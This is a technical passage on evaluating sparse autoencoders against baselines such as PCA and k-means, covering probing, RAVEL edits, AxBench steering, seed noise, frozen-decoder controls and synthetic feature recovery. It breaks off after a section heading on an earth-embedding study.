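A latent with an accurate description may still be a poor tool for finding a concept in text or changing what the model writes. Researchers can test usefulness directly with tasks that have known answers. The result depends on how many labelled examples each method gets, how many latents it can choose from and how much tuning the experimenter does.

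### Three kinds of task

*k-sparse probing* tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a biography describes someone in a given profession. For each question, they averaged every latent over the tokens of each text and picked the k latents whose averages differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. They trained a logistic regression classifier on those k averages from 4,000 texts and measured its accuracy on 1,000 others. Their main results use k = 1.

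*RAVEL* tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others, for example by making the model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French. The experimenter encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the coefficients of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and has the model complete sentences about Paris. A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects the latents. The score is the average of two rates: how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. An edit with no effect gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, while replacing the whole activation with Tokyo's would ideally get 1 and 0. Both average 0.5, so a RAVEL score of 0.6 is only 0.1 better than either of these edits.

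*Steering* pushes the model's output towards a concept. The experimenter typically adds a multiple of one direction to the activations while the model answers an unrelated request, and a judge rates the answer. The multiple has to be large enough to have a visible effect but not so large that it damages the text.

In a fair comparison, every method gets the same labelled examples for choosing latents, a similar number of candidates and the same number of latents to use. For edits, every method also gets the same number of strengths to try. RAVEL's mask doesn't ensure this by itself. The mask has one setting per latent, so a wide SAE has 65,536 settings to train, while PCA on Gemma-2-2B has 2,304. The mask can also copy any number of latents, so reporting how many it copied would show whether one method needed a much larger edit.

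### Choosing from a wider dictionary

Probing with raw channels (the individual coordinates of the residual stream) gave an accuracy of 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All of Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs did significantly better, but picking the best of 65,536 latents is a wider search than picking the best of 2,304 channels.

Searching more candidates raises the best score partly by chance. Suppose that no candidate is related to the concept and that their scores are independent. With 72 positive and 72 negative examples, the best of 2,304 candidates would still have an AUROC of about 0.67 on those examples, and the best of 65,536 about 0.71. With 4,000 examples, the values would be 0.53 and 0.54. On new text they would all fall back to 0.5, so a held-out test removes the inflation, but it doesn't correct a bad choice of latent. When labels are scarce, a latent can outscore the right one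 by chance, and a wider dictionary contains more latents that could do so.

Width also has a real benefit, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a direction close to the concept's. For random directions, this benefit is small. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 2,304 random directions to a given concept would have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.08, and the closest of 65,536 would have about 0.09. So if an SAE beats raw channels by a wide margin on held-out text, the number of candidates alone is unlikely to explain it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that width mattered relatively little for probing with Gemma Scope SAEs, although most of their probes used more than one latent.

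An experimenter can measure the effect of the wider search in several ways:

- Choose from a random 2,304 of the SAE's latents, and repeat with several random subsets. This handicaps the SAE, since most of its concepts will be missing from each subset, so the result is a lower limit.
- Rotate the channels at random 28 times, which gives the baseline 64,512 candidates.
- Shuffle the labels and repeat the selection, which shows how high a score luck can produce on the selection data.
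- Use separate texts for choosing latents, for tuning and for the final test.

The rule for choosing latents can also favour one method. SAEBench picks the latents with the largest difference in means, a measure that depends on scale. Suppose one principal component differs by 3 between the two groups and has a standard deviation of 10 within each, while another differs by 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule picks the first component, which classifies about 56% of texts correctly if the values are normally distributed, even though the second would classify 84% correctly. PCA components and raw channels can vary greatly in scale because of massive activations, so dividing each difference by the standard deviation would make the comparison fairer.

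SAEBench's unlearning test, which involves removing dangerous biological knowledge from the model, has a similar problem. It discards any latent that is active on more than a set share of ordinary text, with limits of 0.1% and 1%. Principal components would fail this filter unless the experimenter sets a higher threshold for counting them as active.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the SAEs' lead over PCA in sparse probing grew substantially as k, the number of latents the probe uses, rose from 1 to 5, so a comparison at k = 1 alone would have understated it. They suggest that SAEs may be particularly good at capturing concepts that need several latents.

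### Adding the reconstruction error back

An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error, x = Dz + b + e. When an experimenter edits the code from z to z′, there are two ways to compute the new activation:

- With the error added back, x′ = x + D(z′ − z).
- Without it, x′ = Dz′ + b.

Several tests, including SAEBench's spurious correlation removal, add the reconstruction error back as standard. The edit then changes only what the chosen latents represent, so a method that reconstructs badly doesn't lose the rest of the activation. Suppose k-means puts Paris and Tokyo in different clusters, and the edit switches Paris to Tokyo's cluster. With the error added back, the edit adds the difference between the two cluster centres to Paris's activation. Without it, the edit replaces the activation with Tokyo's cluster centre, which removes everything specific to Paris. The model might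 then place Paris in Japan, as intended, but it would probably also lose the information about which language is spoken in Paris.

The error can also contain part of the concept the experimenter wants to remove. Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along the direction for a concept, and an SAE latent accounts for 3 of it. Setting that latent to zero leaves 1 if the experimenter adds the error back. If a truncated PCA accounts for only 1, the same procedure leaves 3. Adding the error back prevents the side effects of a poor reconstruction, but it limits how much of a concept the edit can remove.

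Karvonen and colleagues left the reconstruction error out of RAVEL because including it lowered the scores, often by about 0.02. The error for "Paris" may still contain some of the information that Paris is in France, though they didn't test this. Leaving the error out probably does little harm to an accurate SAE's score, but it could greatly lower the score of k-means or truncated PCA. This doesn't affect SAEBench's own PCA baseline, which has no error because it keeps every component.

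Reporting both versions would show how much of a method's score depends on this choice. The experimenter should also run the unedited reconstruction through the model. If the model already gets the language of Paris wrong with that reconstruction, the edit didn't cause the error.

### Better tasks, worse reconstruction

The Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench show why reconstruction can't replace these tests. At L0s below 100, they ranked fifth of seven designs on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. But among the widest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, they led on absorption, spurious correlation removal, RAVEL, sparse probing and *targeted probe perturbation*. That last test switches off the latents for one class, such as dentists, and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Hierarchical designs led by 30–40% on several measures, particularly absorption and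 spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues think the nested dictionaries help by learning general and specific latents together, which avoids feature splitting.

Matryoshka SAEs lead on five of SAEBench's eight measures, but not all of these leads are clear or independent. In a blog post about the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs as only "near best" on sparse probing, where all the SAEs had similar scores. The measures also overlap, since spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation use the same two datasets, biographies and Amazon reviews, which also supply some of the probing questions. RAVEL uses different data and tests the model's own output, so it provides more independent evidence. The lead in spurious correlation removal didn't appear in Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents the relevant concepts weakly.

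Rankings on these tasks can also change when researchers fix a training problem. In the first version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues then improved the training and found that ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They believe the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents.

### Probing against stronger baselines

A researcher can detect a concept by training a classifier on the whole activation, so an SAE that beats a single raw channel may still not be the best tool for the job. In Pythia-1B, such a classifier was 94% accurate on SAEBench's probing questions. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether SAE probes add anything for someone who already has ordinary classifiers.

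Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, chosen by difference in means. The baselines used the raw activation at the last token and included logistic regression, PCA followed by logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, each with ten settings. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing by validation score avoids giving SAEs credit for the best of many test results.

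With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score, evidently because validation scores overstated how good some of them were. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they repeated the experiment with as few as two training examples and with unbalanced classes. Including SAE probes again did not improve the average score. They also tried incorrect training labels and test text that differed from the training text. In both cases, ordinary logistic regression did better on average than a single SAE probe.

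A readable latent can be too narrow. For example, a latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

SAE probes looked much better when only they could use every token. Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over the text and compared these probes with baselines that still used only the last token. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the baselines every token, through a classifier that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent gain had come from giving the SAE more of the text.

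The paper describes 60 datasets, but the shares of 2.2%, 19.6% and 8.7% match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop from 9 wins to 4 is in the expected direction, but its size is uncertain because the sample is small.

Earlier work at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. For its baseline, it took the maximum of each raw channel, as it did for each SAE latent. This favours the SAE because a high latent value usually indicates a concept, while a high value in a single channel means little. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this weak baseline, or the use of only one dataset, may explain the result.

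They did find one case in which an SAE latent had a clear advantage. A latent that responds to ungrammatical text revealed wrong labels in CoLA, a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Logistic regression could find such errors too, but on the mislabelled sentences the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. A classifier with one input is probably less able to fit the errors.

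These experiments test whether SAEs improve a practical toolkit. They don't compare an SAE's dictionary with PCA's at an equal number of latents, so they don't contradict SAEBench's result that SAE latents make better sparse probes than principal components.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with methods that learn a direction for each concept from labelled examples. It tests two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and a language model wrote texts that contained each one. Every supervised method could use 144 training examples per concept.

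For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | How it uses the concept | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
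|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructs a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts the mean of negative examples from the mean of positive ones | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
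| SAE-A | Uses the latent with the highest AUROC on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | Uses the first component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | Trains a classifier on word counts | 0.914 | – |

DiffMean takes almost no computation once the activations are available, and it beat both SAEs and PCA on detection and steering. Labels didn't always help with steering, though. The linear probe, which also uses labels, was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but steered worse than the SAE.

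When Wu and colleagues used labels to choose the latent, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many automatic descriptions were wrong or too narrow. Incorrect descriptions lower the SAEs' scores in particular, because the supervised methods learn the concept from the examples whether or not the original latent represents it. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering, though. A latent that is active when a concept appears may not make the model write about it.

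Even 0.917 isn't strong evidence that a latent represents the concept's meaning, since counting words scored 0.914. The artificial texts evidently contain telltale vocabulary. (The paper also describes two ways of turning token scores into a score for the whole text, the maximum in one place and the mean in another. The mean would dilute a latent that is active on only a few tokens.)

AxBench's results don't show how a PCA dictionary compares with an SAE. Wu and colleagues gave PCA only one candidate, the direction of greatest variance among the positive examples, which need not be related to the concept. For SAE-A, they could choose from thousands of latents. A fair test would fit PCA to general text, as in SAEBench, and use the same 144 examples to choose the best of its components.

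### What changed in the 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can steer about as well as LoRA on AxBench. They changed several parts of the procedure.

| | AxBench | 2026 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | Automatic descriptions of latents | Tags that people gave to Stack Exchange posts |
| Concepts tested | 500 per layer | The 50 best matches between a latent and a tag, for each of 11 forums |
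| Steering | Add a multiple of the latent's direction | Fix the latent's coefficient and add the error back |
| Choice of strength | 14 values, compared on 5 instructions | 20 values, compared on 15 instructions |
| Gemma-2-9B layers | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

The ranking changed because latents were selected and labelled differently. Jørgensen and Hansen measured how often each latent was active in each post and compared this with the post's tags. They discarded rare tags and kept latents that passed a test of their influence on the model's output. They then took the 50 closest matches.

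Their controls make the other changes less likely explanations for the improvement. Steering with 100 randomly chosen latents and their original automatic descriptions gave scores largely consistent with AxBench's. If they tuned those latents in the same way, the finer choice of strength can't account for the improvement. Using sparser SAEs or dropping the test of influence on the output also made little difference. Latents chosen by the new procedure steered better than random ones even under their old descriptions, so the gain came partly from choosing different latents, not only from describing them better.

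Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for every concept.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't run LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, so the new concepts were probably easier. Prompting still outscored the SAEs overall.

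Keeping only the best matches gives the SAE another advantage. Suppose an SAE scores 0.9 on 30 of 100 concepts and 0.1 on the rest, while a supervised method scores 0.6 on all of them. The SAE averages 0.34 over the full list but 0.9 over its best 30 concepts. This could also explain why labels didn't help SAE-A with steering. SAE-A had to supply a latent for every concept on the list, while the new procedure could drop concepts without a good match.

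Whether this selection is fair depends on the claim. The result is reasonable evidence that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, and that a researcher can find them using labels. To show that SAEs match LoRA, the experimenter would have to train LoRA and DiffMean on the same tagged posts and test every method on the same concepts. Alternatively, the experimenter could keep each method's own 50 best concepts, chosen on separate data. The result may also be specific to Gemma, since Jørgensen and Hansen didn't manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its public SAEs.

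### Supervised dictionaries as an upper reference

A raw score doesn't show how much better an SAE could have done. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) provided a reference by building supervised dictionaries for the task in which GPT-2 Small names the person who receives something. Researchers already knew which parts of the model handle this task and what information they use, so the dictionaries could represent that information directly. Researchers can then run the same tests on SAEs and PCA and compare the results with those of the supervised dictionaries. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, this approach requires detailed knowledge of each task, which limits its use in a general benchmark.

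SAEBench includes a similar reference for RAVEL. A supervised method that learns both the mask and directions for the attributes scored 0.87. A useless edit scores 0.5, so an SAE that scored 0.70 would have achieved 0.20 of the supervised method's 0.37 gain, or 54%. The supervised method trained for ten passes over the data and the SAE's mask for two, so part of the remaining gap could come from the difference in training.

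The reference method has to learn the same task that the test measures. On AxBench, a linear probe would be a good upper reference for detection, but it scored below the SAE on steering.

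## Seeds, frozen controls and synthetic data

If an SAE scores 0.72 on a test and PCA scores 0.69, the SAE may be better, or the texts or latents sampled for the test may have happened to suit it. Repeating the evaluation with new random seeds shows how large a gap chance alone can produce. Even a gap larger than that doesn't show that the SAE has found the directions the model uses. To test that, researchers compare trained SAEs with ones whose weights stay at or near random values, and run SAEs on artificial data with known features.

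### Noise in a single score

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran each of SAEBench's tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The SAE stayed the same, so any difference between runs came from random choices in the evaluation. The last column of the table shows how much two scores, each from a single run, must differ to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

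| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, average of its two rates | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing with five latents, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
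| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause (how often the target attribute changes) | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

If a score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ were known exactly, 95% of chance differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs, so he replaced 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The threshold is then 2.776 × √2 × s, or 3.93s.

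For probing with one latent on five datasets, this gives 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035. If the scores of 0.72 and 0.69 came from this test, the gap of 0.03 would be too small to show that the SAE is better. Averaging several evaluations of each method lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, it falls to about 2.3s with three evaluations per method and 1.5s with five. (He gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula.) With three evaluations each, the threshold would be 0.020, so the gap of 0.03 would be large enough.

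These thresholds don't transfer directly to another dictionary. Chanin estimates that the noise varies up to about twofold between SAEs, but his standard deviations for one-latent probing range from 0.003 on a Llama SAE to 0.009 on the Gemma one. An experimenter who compares an SAE with PCA should therefore rerun the evaluation on both. Running more tests also makes a false positive more likely. With eight independent tests and no real difference between the methods, there is a 34% chance that at least one gap exceeds its 95% threshold.

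The noise in RAVEL's two rates mostly cancels out when they are averaged. Each rate has a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but the average's is only 0.001, so runs that changed the target attribute more often must also have disturbed the other attributes more often. Part of the autointerp noise comes from sampling latents. Scoring the same 1,000 latents every time halved the standard deviation on this SAE, though not on a narrower one. An SAE and PCA have no latents in common to reuse in this way, so comparing them requires larger samples.

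### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at intervals. As training went on, squared error, probing and autointerp scores improved, but targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal scores got worse in all four SAEs when the tests switched off 50 or more latents. In the BatchTopK SAEs, spurious correlation removal fell even at its standard setting of ten latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. At the faster rate, the score would drop by about 0.09 over the run, three times the smallest reliable difference.

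Chanin concludes that both metrics are faulty, since they imply that training makes an SAE worse. The decline in scores alone doesn't prove that the metrics are faulty. Training rewards reconstruction, and it might actually spread a concept over more latents, as widening the dictionary seemed to do in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues.

His results on artificial data are stronger evidence. He built an ideal SAE from the true features and their exact activations, but 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on spurious correlation removal with ten latents. This may be because the ideal SAE holds an attribute in one or two latents, so switching off ten also removes unrelated information. With 500 latents, SAEs tended to score lower the better they had recovered the true directions (rank correlation −0.64). On targeted probe perturbation with ten latents, the correlation was about zero.

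Chanin advises against using either metric. Matryoshka SAEs led on five SAEBench measures, including these two, so their results on these two are weak evidence for the design.

### Training seeds and agreement between metrics

Evaluating one SAE many times gives a precise score for that SAE, but it doesn't capture the randomness of training, so it doesn't show which variant is better. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, differing in one setting, with three training seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed a clear difference between the variants, and four of those were basic measures such as squared error. In one-latent probing, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variation in scores and the training seed for 71%.

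PCA results vary little between fits once there is enough data, because the solution doesn't depend on a random starting point. k-means results do depend on the starting centres. A comparison should therefore include several trained SAEs, several k-means fits, and PCA fitted to different samples of text.

Chanin also checked whether different metrics ranked the SAEs in the same order. He averaged the rank correlations between metrics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which differed a lot, but only 0.08 for the four similar variants. Among the similar variants, even the rankings from probing with one latent and probing with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4).

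Each group had only four SAEs, so the individual correlations are rough. But their average was only 0.08, so when SAEs are similar, the number of metrics one wins is almost no evidence that it is better. The metrics might agree more when comparing an SAE with PCA, since those differ more than any two SAEs here, but Chanin's experiments didn't include PCA.

### Frozen baselines

Even a gap that holds up across seeds may not come from the directions an SAE has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* proposes three controls for this, which use the same architecture but restrict what training can change:

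- In a *frozen decoder* SAE, the dictionary directions stay at random values and only the encoder and biases learn.
- In a *soft-frozen decoder* SAE, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In a *frozen encoder* SAE, the encoder weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the dictionary directions learn.

The researchers trained these SAEs and ordinary ones on layer 12 activations from Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. All had 73,728 latents and a target L0 of 160, and received the same data in the same order. The table shows results averaged over three seeds for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has a learned activation threshold.

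| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

The paper's main text reports a variance explained of 0.60 for the frozen encoder, from a single run. On 200 latents per SAE, the autointerp score was 0.90 for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for its soft-frozen version.

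### Whether the baselines match trained SAEs

The baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reconstruct less accurately than fully trained SAEs, although the abstract describes them as matching. The trained SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, the soft-frozen SAE 21%, and the frozen-decoder SAE 42%. If error falls as L0 rises at the rate seen in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 runs, the soft-frozen SAE would need about 2.5 to 3.3 times as many active latents to match the trained one's reconstruction.

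The soft-frozen directions are also far from random. A unit vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction is the sum of 0.8 times that direction and a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Training can point the perpendicular part in almost any direction in the 2,304-dimensional space, so a latent that starts out perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

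The paper calculates that the chance that a soft-frozen direction can reach an arbitrary feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct for exact alignment, but it leaves out the partial alignment that every latent can achieve.

Probing and autointerp use only the latents' activations, which the encoder produces. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the dictionary of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent had another latent's decoder direction. Autointerp stayed at 0.790 and five-latent probing changed only from 0.858 to 0.857, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn its encoder, so good probing and autointerp scores from it don't show that random latents do well on these tests. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the more relevant control for them, and its probing scores were clearly lower than the trained SAE's.

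Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, adjusted to the same L0. It scored 0.694 on autointerp, close to the 0.71 for always answering "no". On five-latent probing, it scored 0.744, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A method that scores 0.75 on five-latent probing is therefore barely better than random weights.

The statistics don't support a general claim that trained and frozen SAEs perform equally well either. The researchers made 30 comparisons between them per metric, across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE did significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on one-latent probing and in 20 on RAVEL.

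A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods perform equally well. On one-latent probing, for example, the trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.721 and the frozen decoder 0.692. With three seeds each, the 95% confidence interval for the trained SAE's lead runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. The autointerp gap of 0.02 is also inconclusive. In Chanin's tests with 200 latents, the standard deviation was 0.010, so two single scores would have to differ by at least 0.028 for the difference to be significant.

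Some of the close RAVEL scores come from cases where the trained SAE also did badly. In Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, barely above the 0.50 that a useless edit scores. The results from Gemma's layer 12 are more informative, because the frozen decoder kept less than a quarter of the trained SAE's lead over a useless edit, while the soft-frozen decoder kept all of it.

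The soft-frozen result on RAVEL is the strongest part of the critique. A stricter version of the test raised the required cosine to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of only 0.31. For a BatchTopK SAE, this increased the unexplained variance from 0.15 to 0.31 but lowered the RAVEL score only from 0.720 to 0.681. A high RAVEL score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's directions are close to the model's own.

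These controls test what training adds to an SAE, not whether an SAE is better than PCA. Some frozen decoders used directions drawn evenly from all directions, and others used directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. PCA also chooses its directions from the covariance alone. In BatchTopK SAEs, the covariance-based directions explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% for the evenly drawn ones. Fully trained SAEs explained 85%, so most of the improvement over evenly drawn directions came from information that the covariance doesn't contain.

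Simple methods need controls too. The control for PCA can be a random set of perpendicular directions, and the control for k-means can use randomly chosen activations as the centres. If a frozen SAE beats PCA by nearly as much as a trained SAE does, most of the advantage comes from having more latents to choose from, or from the encoder, rather than from the learned directions.

### Recovering known features

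*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tests SAEs on artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 known features. The features are 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the total number of features and the approximate number in each activation.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

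In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The low percentages are less surprising given this distribution of feature frequencies. The most common 7–9% of features make up 50–59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the rest. The most common 43% make up about 99% of occurrences, yet TopK explained no more variance than the other SAEs. Two SAEs could therefore have the same reconstruction score here but very different dictionaries.

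The test also has unusually many features for its number of dimensions. The 3,200 features are random directions in 100 dimensions, so a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour, which makes the features hard to separate. The features occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in text.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more structured test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time, and the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Some features tend to occur together. Two-thirds of all features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is.

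They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because they expect SAEs for real language models to have fewer latents than features too. Two scores measure how well the SAEs recover the true features. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each learned direction with a different true feature and averages the absolute cosine similarities. The *F1 score* treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 has an F1 of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

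Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, which supports their lead on SAEBench without relying on the two doubtful metrics. MP-SAEs, which encode by matching pursuit, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, MP-SAEs explained more variance while their MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that the more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between features. The MP-SAE's strong reconstruction of handwritten digits, described earlier, may therefore not mean that its dictionary was better.

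The best SAE F1 was about 0.88, while logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because each logistic regression classifier had a tuned activation threshold, while an SAE latent counted as active whenever it was above zero.

The two papers report conflicting results for Matryoshka SAEs on this benchmark. In *Sanity Checks*, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. *Sanity Checks* measured recovery as the average cosine between each true feature and its nearest learned direction, which includes features that a narrow SAE has no room for. The training also differed, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a term to the Matryoshka loss that reduced the number of dead latents.

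*Sanity Checks* reports eight runs, covering four SAE designs at two L0s each. Ranking the SAEs by variance explained gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery. TopK at k = 20 explained 90% of the variance with an average cosine of 0.64, while BatchTopK explained 80% with 0.32. BatchTopK usually reconstructs at least as well as TopK, so the BatchTopK SAEs may have trained badly. Low recovery in these runs is therefore weaker evidence against reconstruction scores than the matching pursuit result is.

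Neither group tested PCA or k-means on this data. The data's design would put PCA at a disadvantage, because PCA can have at most 768 components here, enough to match less than 5% of the features. MCC would not reflect this limit, because it averages only over matched pairs.

F1 has the opposite problem. A principal component is positive on about half of all activations, so if it represents a feature that occurs on 1% of them, its precision can't exceed about 2% and its F1 can't exceed 0.04. A fair test would tune a threshold for every method and report how many features each one recovers.

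A bigger limitation is that the data consist of sparse, overlapping directions, which is the structure SAEs assume. PCA losing on such data would show that SAEs can exploit that structure, not that language models have it. An experimenter could also generate data from clusters, or from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations. If an SAE beat PCA by as much on the normally distributed data as on real activations, sparse features would not be needed to explain its advantage.

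## A published comparison checked step by step

An experimenter can work through the choices described so far in eight steps:

1. State the claim in one sentence that names the data, the methods and the score. Decide whether it concerns compact description, faithfulness to the model, readability or usefulness on a task.
2. Choose the quantity to hold equal, usually L0, and one alternative, such as code length. If the result changes under the alternative, report both.
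3. Give the baseline its best form. If the SAE chooses its latents separately for each input, let PCA do the same.
4. Write down the formula for each score and the rule for leaving out inputs, and apply both to every method.
5. Run every method at several sparsity levels that cover the range people will use.
6. Add at least one measure that played no part in training any of the methods.
7. Repeat the runs with different seeds, and include a control that has the SAE's architecture but not its learned directions.
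8. Report all the budgets in one table, next to the scores.

### The study and its claim

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* is a good test of the procedure because it includes more baselines and controls than usual. The researchers studied vectors that two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, compute from satellite images. Each vector summarises a year of observations of one 10-metre pixel of land, using 64 numbers in AlphaEarth and 128 in Tessera.

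Because these vectors are not language-model activations, there are no later layers to run and no next-token loss to measure, so patched loss has no direct equivalent. The codes are also much denser relative to the size of the vector. Sixteen active latents are a quarter of AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, while 64 active latents are less than 3% of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. We therefore can't conclude from these results how SAEs and PCA compare on a language model.

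The main claim is that SAEs describe both sets of vectors more compactly than every baseline, reconstructing them better at matched sparsity. The table shows the variance explained with about 16 active latents per pixel.

| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.973 | 0.919 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.934 | 0.828 |
| PCA, 16 components chosen per pixel | 0.88 | 0.72 |
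| SAE with frozen decoder | 0.775 | 0.534 |
| PCA, first 16 components | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| ICA, 16 components | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| NMF, 16 components | 0.684 | 0.503 |
| Raw dimensions, 16 with the most variance | 0.325 | 0.124 |

### What equal L0 leaves unequal

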